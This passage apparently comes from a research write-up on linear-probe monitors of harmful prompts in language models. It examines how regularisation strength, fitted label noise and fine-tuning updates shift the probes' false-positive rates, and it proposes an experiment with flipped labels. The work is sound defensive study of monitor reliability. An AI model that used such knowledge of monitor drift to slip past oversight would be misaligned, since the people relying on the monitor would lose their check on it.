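
Shire and Kim provide a little evidence for this. They also trained probes with the default C = 1. With 3,200 prompts and at least 3,584 dimensions in most of their models, such a probe could probably fit almost every label, including the wrong ones. Across all layers and updates in the first half, the largest drop in AUROC was 0.157 for these probes and 0.106 for the strongly penalised ones. This suggests that the direction of a weakly penalised probe can be less stable, but the comparison covers only the worst cases and measures ranking, not false alarms. Shire and Kim had also predicted that the shift in scores, relative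 to their spread, would be larger for the more strongly penalised probe. That prediction failed, but the failure doesn't establish that the shift is larger for the weakly penalised one.

Other results suggest that the update matters more than the details of the probe. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the ratios of false-positive rates stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the original ratios in all nine cells. Running the same model on a different type of GPU changed some activations slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% at either penalty.

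The rest is conjecture. Suppose the signal alone gives logits on harmless inputs a standard deviation of 1, and the probe has fitted wrong labels through a weight of 1,000 on an unrelated direction in which activations have a standard deviation of 0.001. That direction adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1, which brings the total to 1.41. If an update moves every activation by 0.003 along that direction, every logit rises by 3, or 2.1 standard deviations, and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises from 1% to 42%. The same shift wouldn't change the logits of a probe with no weight on that direction. An increase this large requires the update to move activations along such a direction by more than they normally vary, and neither study measures whether that happens.

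Noise might also make a probe drift less. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on general instructions and on two safety datasets. The safety data moved harmless activations towards the harmful side of the probe, with a cosine between 0.035 and 0.059. These values are small, but a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only 0.012, and the general instructions gave between −0.001 and −0.003. The false-positive rate also missed its target by much more after fine-tuning on the safety data. Each fine-tune ran only once, and one of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the other gave similar results. If an update changes how the model represents harmfulness, a probe that follows this representation closely picks up the whole shift, while one that wrong labels have tilted away from it might pick up less but would also be worse at detecting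 harmful prompts.

An experiment could settle whether fitting label noise makes monitors less stable by flipping a known share of the training labels, then training one probe briefly and another until it fits them all. Before the model is updated, each probe would get its own threshold, set to flag 1% of the same harmless prompts. If fitting the noise does make monitors less stable, the second probe's false-positive rate should move further from 1% after the update than the first's, and the difference should grow with the flip rate.
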